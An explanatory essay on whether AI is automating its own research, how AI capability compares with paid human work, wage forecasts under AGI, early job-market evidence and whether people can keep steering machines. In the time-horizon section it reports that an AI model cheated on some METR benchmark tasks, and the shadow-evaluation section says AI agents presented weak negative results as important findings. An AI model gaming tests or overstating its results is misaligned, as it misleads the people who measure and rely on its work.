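An AI system that can improve a known score may still be unable to decide which questions are worth asking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

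Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, but these scores were too low to be near misses.

The agents understood the questions, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. They then tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but they responded to the reviews mainly by adding caveats. Each left more than half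 of its budget for running the model unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared, which makes it less likely that a single model or badly designed software caused them. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have since released stronger models.

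Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one at a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues give this little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

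The result is directly relevant to Clark's forecast. Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks it may not need to. In his view, the field advances mostly when people enlarge a working system, see what breaks and fix it. He quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration, and argues that AI can already do much of the perspiration. Systems with little creativity could therefore still improve themselves, although more slowly than creative ones.

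The agents in the shadow evaluations started with ideas much like the experts' own, but they failed to notice that their evidence was too weak, to abandon an approach that wasn't working, or to use the time and money they had left. These are ordinary parts of a researcher's job and belong to the 99 per cent that Edison called perspiration. Clark may be right that the field needs little inspiration, but if machines can't do these things reliably, people still have to be involved in even unglamorous research.

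### Is AI progress getting faster?

If automated research had started runaway self-improvement, AI should be improving faster and faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one of the few measures that cover several years. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and reached 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 9 points a year in the first period and 14 in the second.

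Progress has therefore sped up, but the timing doesn't fit automated research as the cause. Epoch AI dates the change to about April 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents put in as many hours as its researchers. The trend has been fairly steady since the change. Scores rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Astra. That is slightly above the trend, but two models are too few to show a new acceleration.

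AI could be contributing to progress even if the line is steady, because problems tend to get harder as a field advances and companies might have needed the agents' help just to keep up the pace. Equal yearly rises in the index could also represent very different gains in what the systems can do, since a point is not a fixed amount of useful ability. Anthropic looked at the question more directly and reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller effect is still possible, and Anthropic had said in May that it saw "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

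Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. They put the gain at about 9 per cent per index point, about 60 per cent of the 15 per cent needed.

Feedback of that strength could still change the industry greatly, though it would not cause an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, each improvement would lead to 0.6 of another, so one improvement would lead to a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or 2.5. Progress could eventually be two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI's help, but it would slow down if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

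### Why can machines do more of the work without speeding up progress?

Research has several steps, and the slowest ones limit its overall speed. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code, three waiting for experiments, and three choosing ideas and checking results. Agents that write code ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 weeks, making the project 56 per cent faster. If they also produced so much code that checking it took another two weeks, the gain would shrink to 19 per cent.

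Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it already affects Anthropic. Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and the main constraint is now people's ability to review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says overall progress will probably not keep up with its figures for agent use.

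A shortage of chips can have the same effect. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, which suggests that researchers already had more experiments in mind than they could run. If so, agents that propose more experiments may only add to the number waiting for chips.

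OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI also has far more computing power than it had then, so the increase doesn't show how much AI agents contributed.

These bottlenecks may not last. If agents learned to review code and judge results as well as they write programs, several of the slow steps would speed up together, and progress could accelerate sharply after years in which automation seemed to make little difference. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, people keep control of the direction while AI makes them far more productive, or AI takes over the whole loop. Anthropic places itself on the second path and says full self-improvement has not arrived.

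### What would show that the loop sustains itself?

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a company fixed the number of its researchers and chips, let each new model help develop the next, and measured how quickly the models improved. If each generation brought larger gains, or equal gains in less time, the loop would be sustaining itself. No company is likely to do this with its best models, because it would fall behind competitors that were still buying chips.

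A smaller experiment would be practical. Two equally skilled teams would work on the same research problem with the same computing budget, one using the newest agents and the other using last year's. They would be judged by how much they improved a model, not how much code they wrote. Repeating this with each new generation of agents would show how much a given rise in AI ability increases research productivity, a number that Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate roughly. To indicate runaway improvement, that number would have to stay above the threshold for several generations, because runaway improvement and improvement that fizzles out look much alike at the start.

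Some of the problems would also have to be open-ended, where nobody can say in advance what score to improve. Otherwise a team might seem to be accelerating only because its agents are good at the most easily measured part of research. Shadow evaluations could supply such problems, especially if the reviewers did not know which papers came from machines.

OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The most useful figures to publish would be the human hours and computing power used to achieve each gain in ability. If both fell from one model to the next while progress got faster, that would be much stronger evidence for Altman's claim than the number of hours agents work or the share of research they lead.

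## Would people lose the ability to compete with machines?

"Unable to compete" can mean that machines do a task better than people, or that people can no longer earn a living from it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet top players still make a living from chess because audiences and sponsors pay for games between people. People can also lose work to machines that do it worse. Telephone menus identify what callers want less reliably than receptionists do, but they took over much of the work because they cost almost nothing.

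### What can machines do better in late 2026?

METR, an American research group that tests AI systems, produces the best-known figures for time horizons. It gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and finds how long a task can be, measured by how long people take, for a system to succeed half the time. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR pays people extra for speed or success and averages the times of those who succeed, while the AI systems have no time limit. By this measure, GPT-4 could do tasks of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 reached 3.5 hours in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026.

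A horizon of sixteen hours is two working days, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven more doublings. The horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run, while METR's January 2026 figures show it doubling every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would reach a working year between late 2027 and the spring of 2030, about two decades before 2050.

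That doesn't mean employers could hand over a year's work by then, since few would keep a worker who failed at half of all assignments. Also, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Horizons also depend on test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts a newer model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks, when the model can't write out its reasoning before it answers.

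The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include jewellery designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

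The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index launched and 15.8 per cent in the latest results. Import AI (2026) dates these results to October 2025 and July 2026. Some of the rise may come from a better set-up, since the testers raised the spending limit from $30 to $150 a project for the leading model, Claude Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. A sixfold rise in nine months is still very fast, but the best system fails on about five projects in six.

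AI systems did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer. They could produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. So the fact that a system can complete software tasks that take people a long time doesn't show that it can do other kinds of work that take them just as long.

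If every project used Fable 5's full $150 limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, including the cost of failed attempts, compared with an average of $633 for a project done by a person. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished below the limit, but a client would also have to work out which results to reject.

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with clients, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks come with clear instructions and are largely self-contained. Even a perfect score would not mean that machines could take over a whole profession, because part of the job is finding out what the client needs.

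In a study of text conversations about politics, AI systems were more persuasive than elite human debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, were paid to research them in advance and could win cash prizes. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a debater or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After another eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

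The AI had this advantage because it wrote more, and faster, than the debaters. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This result offers little protection to people who persuade others for a living, because employers have no reason to slow the AI down.

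In another experiment, AI systems competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and AI raised 21.3 pence more. But people forgot much of what had persuaded them. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the appeals for money, neither group's effect was detectable. The experiments used only text conversations between strangers, so they don't show how AI would do against a canvasser on a doorstep or a salesperson the customer has known for years.

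Machines are much further behind in physical work, except in places designed for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, while more than 3 billion people have jobs. Most of these robots repeat set movements, which are of little use in homes, hospitals and building sites because those places change from day to day. Even if someone designed a good robot tomorrow, factories would have to build millions of them, whereas a company can copy a program as soon as it has the chips to run it. Whether machines can do nearly all work by 2050 therefore depends partly on how fast factories can build robots.

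### Could people still trade with machines that do everything better?

In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Each should make the goods in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning those for which it gives up less of other things. The same reasoning applies to people and machines. Suppose a worker called Ana and a machine can both translate documents and pack boxes:

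| | Pages translated per hour | Boxes packed per hour | Translation given up per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 50 | 20 | 2.5 pages |
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 0.5 pages |

In an hour, a machine can translate 50 pages or pack 20 boxes, while a worker named Ana can translate one page or pack two boxes. In the time it takes to pack one box, the machine could translate two and a half pages, but Ana could translate only half a page. If Ana packs for ten hours, she fills 20 boxes and frees the machine for one hour, in which it translates 50 pages. If she spent the ten hours translating, she would finish only 10. So the machine's owner has a good reason to hire her, although the machine is better at both jobs.

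The same example puts a ceiling on her pay. Ten hours of her packing save one machine-hour. If a machine-hour costs $1, nobody will pay her more than $1 for the ten hours, or $0.10 an hour. In general:

highest hourly wage = price of a machine-hour ÷ hours the person needs to do the same work

Comparative advantage determines which job Ana should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will pay for food and rent. If the machine costs $200 an hour, she could earn up to $20 an hour, so whether she can make a living depends on the machine's cost.

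Machines differ from the countries in Ricardo's theory of trade because their number can grow in response to demand. England could not create more Portuguese workers when their work was valuable. But if an hour of machine work sells for much more than it costs to provide, companies will build more machines until the price falls. Ricardo's theory shows gains from dividing work between a fixed number of people and machines, which doesn't guarantee that people will benefit if the number of machines can grow.

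A low wage might still buy a reasonable life if machines made most goods very cheap. If food and clothes become ten times cheaper, $1 buys as much of them as $10 used to. But workers could struggle to afford things that machines can't make cheap, such as land in a city where the owners of data centres and their customers also want it.

Hiring someone also takes time. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcasters Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison that people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that AI would still trade with people because it can't spend the same time on two jobs. But if explaining the job to Ana and checking her boxes took more machine time than packing them, the owner wouldn't hire her even if she worked for free.

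### How much would a machine worker cost?

The estimates of the brain's computing power suggest a rough ceiling on wages once software can do a whole job. Suppose that an H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second, rents for $2 an hour, and that computing per dollar keeps rising by 30 per cent a year, as Epoch AI estimates. By 2050, the same computing would cost about 1/540 as much.

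| Operations per second needed to match a person | Chips needed | Wage ceiling now | Wage ceiling in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 0.1 | $0.20 | less than $0.001 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 10 | $20 | $0.04 |
| 10^18 (a high estimate) | 1,000 | $2,000 | $3.70 |

These ceilings don't limit most wages yet, because the software to do most jobs doesn't exist. The table also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and electricity, and the chance that better software will reduce the computing needed. Still, it shows why the price of computing matters. At the high estimate, even if machines could match people at every task today, almost nobody would lose a job to them, because nobody would pay $2,000 an hour to replace a cleaner. But by 2050, even this ceiling would be below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

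### Will people go the way of horses?

The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses in 1983. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reported that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, then fell to about 3 million by 1960. The value of the animals' work had fallen below the cost of feeding and stabling them, even though they could pull as well as before.

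The comparison holds only if machines can replace people in every kind of work, as engines replaced horses. People can learn far more kinds of work than horses can, so replacing them would take much longer. Unlike horses, people can also own machines and vote for taxes on them. That might protect their incomes, but it wouldn't raise the value of their labour.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) explains why wages might rise for a long time before they fall. Machines make human work more valuable when they get better at jobs they already do, as faster computers did for programmers, but less valuable when they take over jobs that people were doing. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and wages rise. Once they are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices kept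 falling at Epoch AI's rate, wages would halve every 2.6 years. Meanwhile, the economy would grow at least ten times as fast as before.

Hanson's result assumes that computers can eventually do nearly every job and that they keep getting cheaper relative to the things workers buy. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh test the first assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines learn to do increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have more to do and wages may rise forever. If people can do tasks only up to some level of complexity, machines reach that level and wages collapse.

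Wages can also fall before machines can do everything. If machines take over tasks faster than the economy adds capital such as factories and equipment, too many people compete for the remaining work. So two forecasters could agree on the date of full automation and still disagree about wages in the decade before it.

### What happens to wages after AGI?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo asks what people would still do, and what they would earn, if AGI existed. In his model, AGI means that enough computing power can do any useful work, including physical work through robots. The model also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

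He divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or food, must grow for the economy to keep growing. "Supplementary" work is pleasant or useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists may be examples of supplementary work.

Restrepo shows why machines would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, although Ricardo's theory might suggest leaving some kinds entirely to people. Suppose machines produce all the energy and people grow all the food. As computing power keeps doubling, energy production can soar, but food production can't, because the number of people stays about the same. The economy would then gain more by moving some computing power into farming. The same reasoning applies to any other bottleneck work left to people.

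People can still work alongside machines. A farmer whose job would otherwise take ten chips earns what those ten chips' work is worth. Supplementary workers earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise it would be worth replacing them. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop growing, while the economy keeps growing with the supply of chips.

Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. In the model, this share can't exceed workers' share of the combined computing power of workers and computers. According to the figures Restrepo cites, the world's computers did about 10^18 operations per second in 2007 and can do about 10^21 now. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 per brain, eight billion brains would do 8 × 10^25, which is 80,000 times as much as today's computers. If the world's computing power continues to grow a thousandfold every 16 to 18 years, it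 will match that total around 2050, and labour could then receive at most half of all income. With other estimates of the brain's computing power, this would happen between the mid-2040s and the mid-2060s.

Restrepo doesn't give a date, and the date here is no more reliable than the brain estimates behind it. It also assumes that AGI will already exist by then and that computers need as much computation as a brain does to do the same work.

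A shrinking share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and work exactly as before. They could produce as much as they used to, so competition outside the zone should pay workers as a whole at least that much. This is a good answer to Hanson's model, in which wages fall. The results differ because of the second assumption. Hanson lets computers become ever cheaper relative to other goods. In Restrepo's model, computing eventually produces nearly everything, so its price relative to other goods levels off, and so do wages.

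But the argument about the zone works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid the owners of data centres for both. Restrepo thinks the resulting loss would be limited, partly because AGI would help supply more land and energy. Even if he is right, his guarantee covers total wages, not each person's wage. An accountant's wage could fall almost to zero while a nurse's wage rose by more than the accountant lost.

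How AGI arrives affects how hard such losses are. If computing power is scarce, companies first automate the jobs that need the least of it, and workers move gradually into other jobs. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough can eliminate a job almost at once. Meanwhile, workers whose jobs are still safe may earn much higher pay, but only until machines can do their work too, when the extra pay suddenly ends.

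### What could keep human work valuable?

Scarce computing power can protect wages for a time. Even after software can do people's work, companies have to decide where to use their chips, and replacing cleaners may be one of the least profitable uses. This protection weakens as the supply of chips grows, so it could delay a fall in wages from, for example, 2040 to 2060, but it probably would not prevent one.

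An essential task that machines can never do would have a much larger effect. Suppose every restaurant meal needs cooking and a human waiter, and machines make the cooking almost free. Nearly the whole price of the meal then goes to the waiter. As diners get richer and eat out more, waiters' wages rise too. Restrepo's results depend on his assumption that enough computing can replace people in every essential task, which rules out cases like this one.

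There would also have to be enough of this work. If the economy needed people only as waiters, everyone else would apply for those jobs, and wages would fall unless diners wanted far more meals. Laws can also reserve work for people, such as by requiring a human judge, but governments would have to keep those laws even when a machine was cheaper and more accurate.

People may also want human service for its own sake. Chess spectators, for example, pay to see a contest between people, not the best possible moves. Restrepo doubts that this preference extends very far. He suggests that few people would insist on an ordinary therapist if they could have an AI that worked like a team of the world's best, knew them perfectly and never got tired. The persuasion experiments give him some support, since participants in the charity study rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than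 the professional canvassers. But these were short chats about a donation, so they are weak evidence of whom people would want beside them when they are dying.

A preference for human workers also has to create enough jobs at decent pay. Millions of people play chess, but only a few earn a living from it. Nursing, teaching and hospitality could employ many more if their customers had money to spend. If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, those jobs would depend on what the owners wanted to buy, unless governments shared the income more widely.

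### Have jobs begun to disappear?

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for American employers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers each month until June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect.

They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed of the five groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer jobs than if their employment had grown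 as fast as in the other three groups, compared with 15 per cent fewer a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Most of the difference came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. We would expect this if AI were replacing beginners, who mostly know what textbooks contain, while helping experienced staff, who know things nobody has written down. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys.

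Other economists blame remote work for the falling share of junior hires. Desk jobs that people can do from home are often also jobs that AI can help with, so the two influences are hard to separate. In *The broken ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared occupations with high and low exposure to each, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, higher exposure to either went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared.

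The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. A beginner who works from home is harder to train and supervise, so companies may have preferred experienced staff. According to OPB, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work helped explain unemployment among young graduates and that AI did not.

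Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, years after offices emptied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they allow for remote work, and that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position. The two causes may also be connected. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post on the blog Forked Lightning, suggests that the pandemic turned junior office work into separate digital tasks, which are easier to hand to a machine. A company that already sends a junior analyst written instructions and gets back a file could send the same instructions to an AI system.

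Graduates may be struggling for other reasons too. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) mentions that students who spent the pandemic out of the classroom may have learned less and have weaker social skills. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen over three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. It takes this as a sign that AI is not behind the weak labour market. That is a reasonable point about youth unemployment in general, but it doesn't explain why young workers in exposed occupations did so much worse than those in others.

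Direct reports of AI layoffs are hard to interpret. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts are a small fraction of the total. Companies may leave AI out of their explanations to avoid bad publicity, or mention it because efficiency sounds better to investors than falling sales.

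### Can today's job figures tell us about 2050?

Employment figures show what machines have already replaced at today's prices. The economic models predict that the main effect will come later, when machines can do a whole job for less than the worker costs. Until then, better machines can raise employment. The number of American horses kept growing for decades after the first railways because trains brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. Someone in 1900 who used that growth to forecast the demand for horses in 1950 would have been badly wrong.

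The same data can't support the gloomy forecast either. The 19 per cent gap among the youngest workers might grow, or it might close as companies find that they need beginners to become the next experts. A few years of payroll records don't show whether some essential tasks will always need people, which is the assumption on which the models differ most.

Prices would be an earlier warning sign than job losses. For the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the useful comparison is between the professional's fee and the full cost of getting an acceptable result from a machine, including failed attempts and the time a client spends checking. If that cost fell below the fee for most kinds of work, including physical work done by robots, wages would come under pressure even if employment were still high. If machines passed every test but their results stayed more expensive than people's,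 most workers could still compete, even with machines that did the work better.

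## Could people keep a role by steering machines?

Even machines that worked better and more cheaply than people would need goals, and someone might have to correct them when they went wrong. People's chances of keeping this steering role depend on whether their involvement still improves the results and, if it doesn't, whether they can keep the power to decide anyway.

### Control as a job

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and think people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their view, a growing share of people's work will be to work with AI and control it.

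Their model is the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over most heavy manual work, and many factory workers now set up, watch and repair machines. In slides for a talk, Narayanan summed up the prospects for labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. An AI system might be better than any accountant at finding fraud and still have no access to the company's bank account. It gets that power only if someone grants it, so people can stay in charge of very capable systems by limiting what they are allowed to do. This distinction is useful, but it holds less well for persuasion, because a persuasive system can get people to act for it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed political opinions more than elite debaters did.

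The hope that people will keep a role by steering machines fits the present fairly well. Derek Thompson quotes François Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. OpenAI's researchers still choose the questions and judge the answers, while agents do much of the work in between.

The comparison with factories is weaker as a guide to 2050. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a forum post, asks what would be left for people once machines could do that too. Controlling AI is also mental work, so a good enough machine might do it better. The post interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions of even a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. If so, the person in control would mainly approve decisions.

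Some jobs are already moving toward steering machines. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes accounting and call-centre work in which the remaining human role is largely to validate. People sign off filings, or take over calls that the AI can't resolve. But there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone. If the AI resolved four calls in five, a call centre would need only a fifth of its staff unless the number of calls rose.

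### A passing stage or a merger?

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later funded some of the research behind the internet, proposed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people would set the goals while computers did the routine work. In 1957 he had tracked his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he could then understand at a glance, and he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they needed.

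Licklider wanted computers to take over that work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that the program didn't cover. OpenAI's researchers now work with agents in a similar way.

But Licklider didn't expect the partnership to be permanent. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A group studying future Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500, and the partnership is still going more than sixty years later.

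Licklider also noticed that some large computer systems of his time were supposed to be fully automatic, but their operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He wrote that these people were there "more to help than to be helped". Someone who handles the calls a machine can't resolve may look like its supervisor but actually be doing that work only until the next version can.

Kurzweil's alternative is that people merge with the machines, so nobody has to steer them from outside. But he also expected that the computers built in one year in the mid-2040s would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. If everyone had an equal share of those computers, the biological brain would supply about a billionth of each merged mind's computing, so merging would not preserve much of a role for the brain as a source of good ideas.

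Merging with machines could still preserve human control if the biological part chose the goals and the rest carried them out. But the merged person would face the same difficulties as any other supervisor, because biological neurons would have to keep up with far faster machinery. Kurzweil also expects the extra neurons to be in the cloud, so a company would probably run them. People would need good reasons to trust that the company could not change their thoughts or switch off part of their minds.

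### Does a human partner still improve the result?

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In his 1993 talk, Vinge suggested that tournaments should admit teams of people and computers, to see whether a team could play better than either alone. In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

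In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs. They finished ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters but were very good at querying their programs and deciding which one to trust. For years, people cited this result as evidence that a person and a machine together would beat a machine alone.

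As the programs improved, however, people found fewer mistakes to correct. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and most events allow computers, nearly all games between the best players now end in draws. This makes it hard to tell when people stopped contributing, or whether they still contribute a little. But the period in which a person clearly improved on the best programs seems to have lasted less than twenty years.

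Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may become unnecessary more quickly there than in other work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together.

On average, people and machines together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference from the better partner was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results, instead of the 50th.

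The average hides a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. Both used the same design, and the AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
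|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People who knew birds could spot many of the AI's mistakes. People judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so when they overruled the AI they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

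This matters for steering because in more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. If AI keeps improving, more tasks will move from the first row of the table to the second, where the person with the final say makes the result worse.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small sample.

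Both reviews probably make combinations of people and machines look slightly worse than they are. They compare each combination with whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, and when two partners are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. An employer also has to choose before knowing the scores. Neither review can provide evidence about tasks that people and machines can do only together.

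Dividing tasks better between people and AI may recover some of the loss. In the newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. The earlier review had found no reliable effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. Dividing the work can delay the point at which people add nothing, but it helps only while they do some part better than AI, and there may not always be such a part.

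### Why the right to decide is different

People often have the right to make a decision even when their involvement doesn't improve it. A patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, and shareholders can dismiss a manager who understands the business far better than they do. People could therefore stop adding value to the work of machines and still keep the right to decide what the machines do.

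People also have a good reason to keep a role in steering machines. The experiments on human-AI teams mostly scored decisions against a right answer, such as whether a hotel review was fake. If a town is choosing between a park and a car park, a machine can predict how each would affect traffic, but the right choice depends largely on what the residents want. Their vote would still matter even if a machine could predict it perfectly, because they might want to change their minds.

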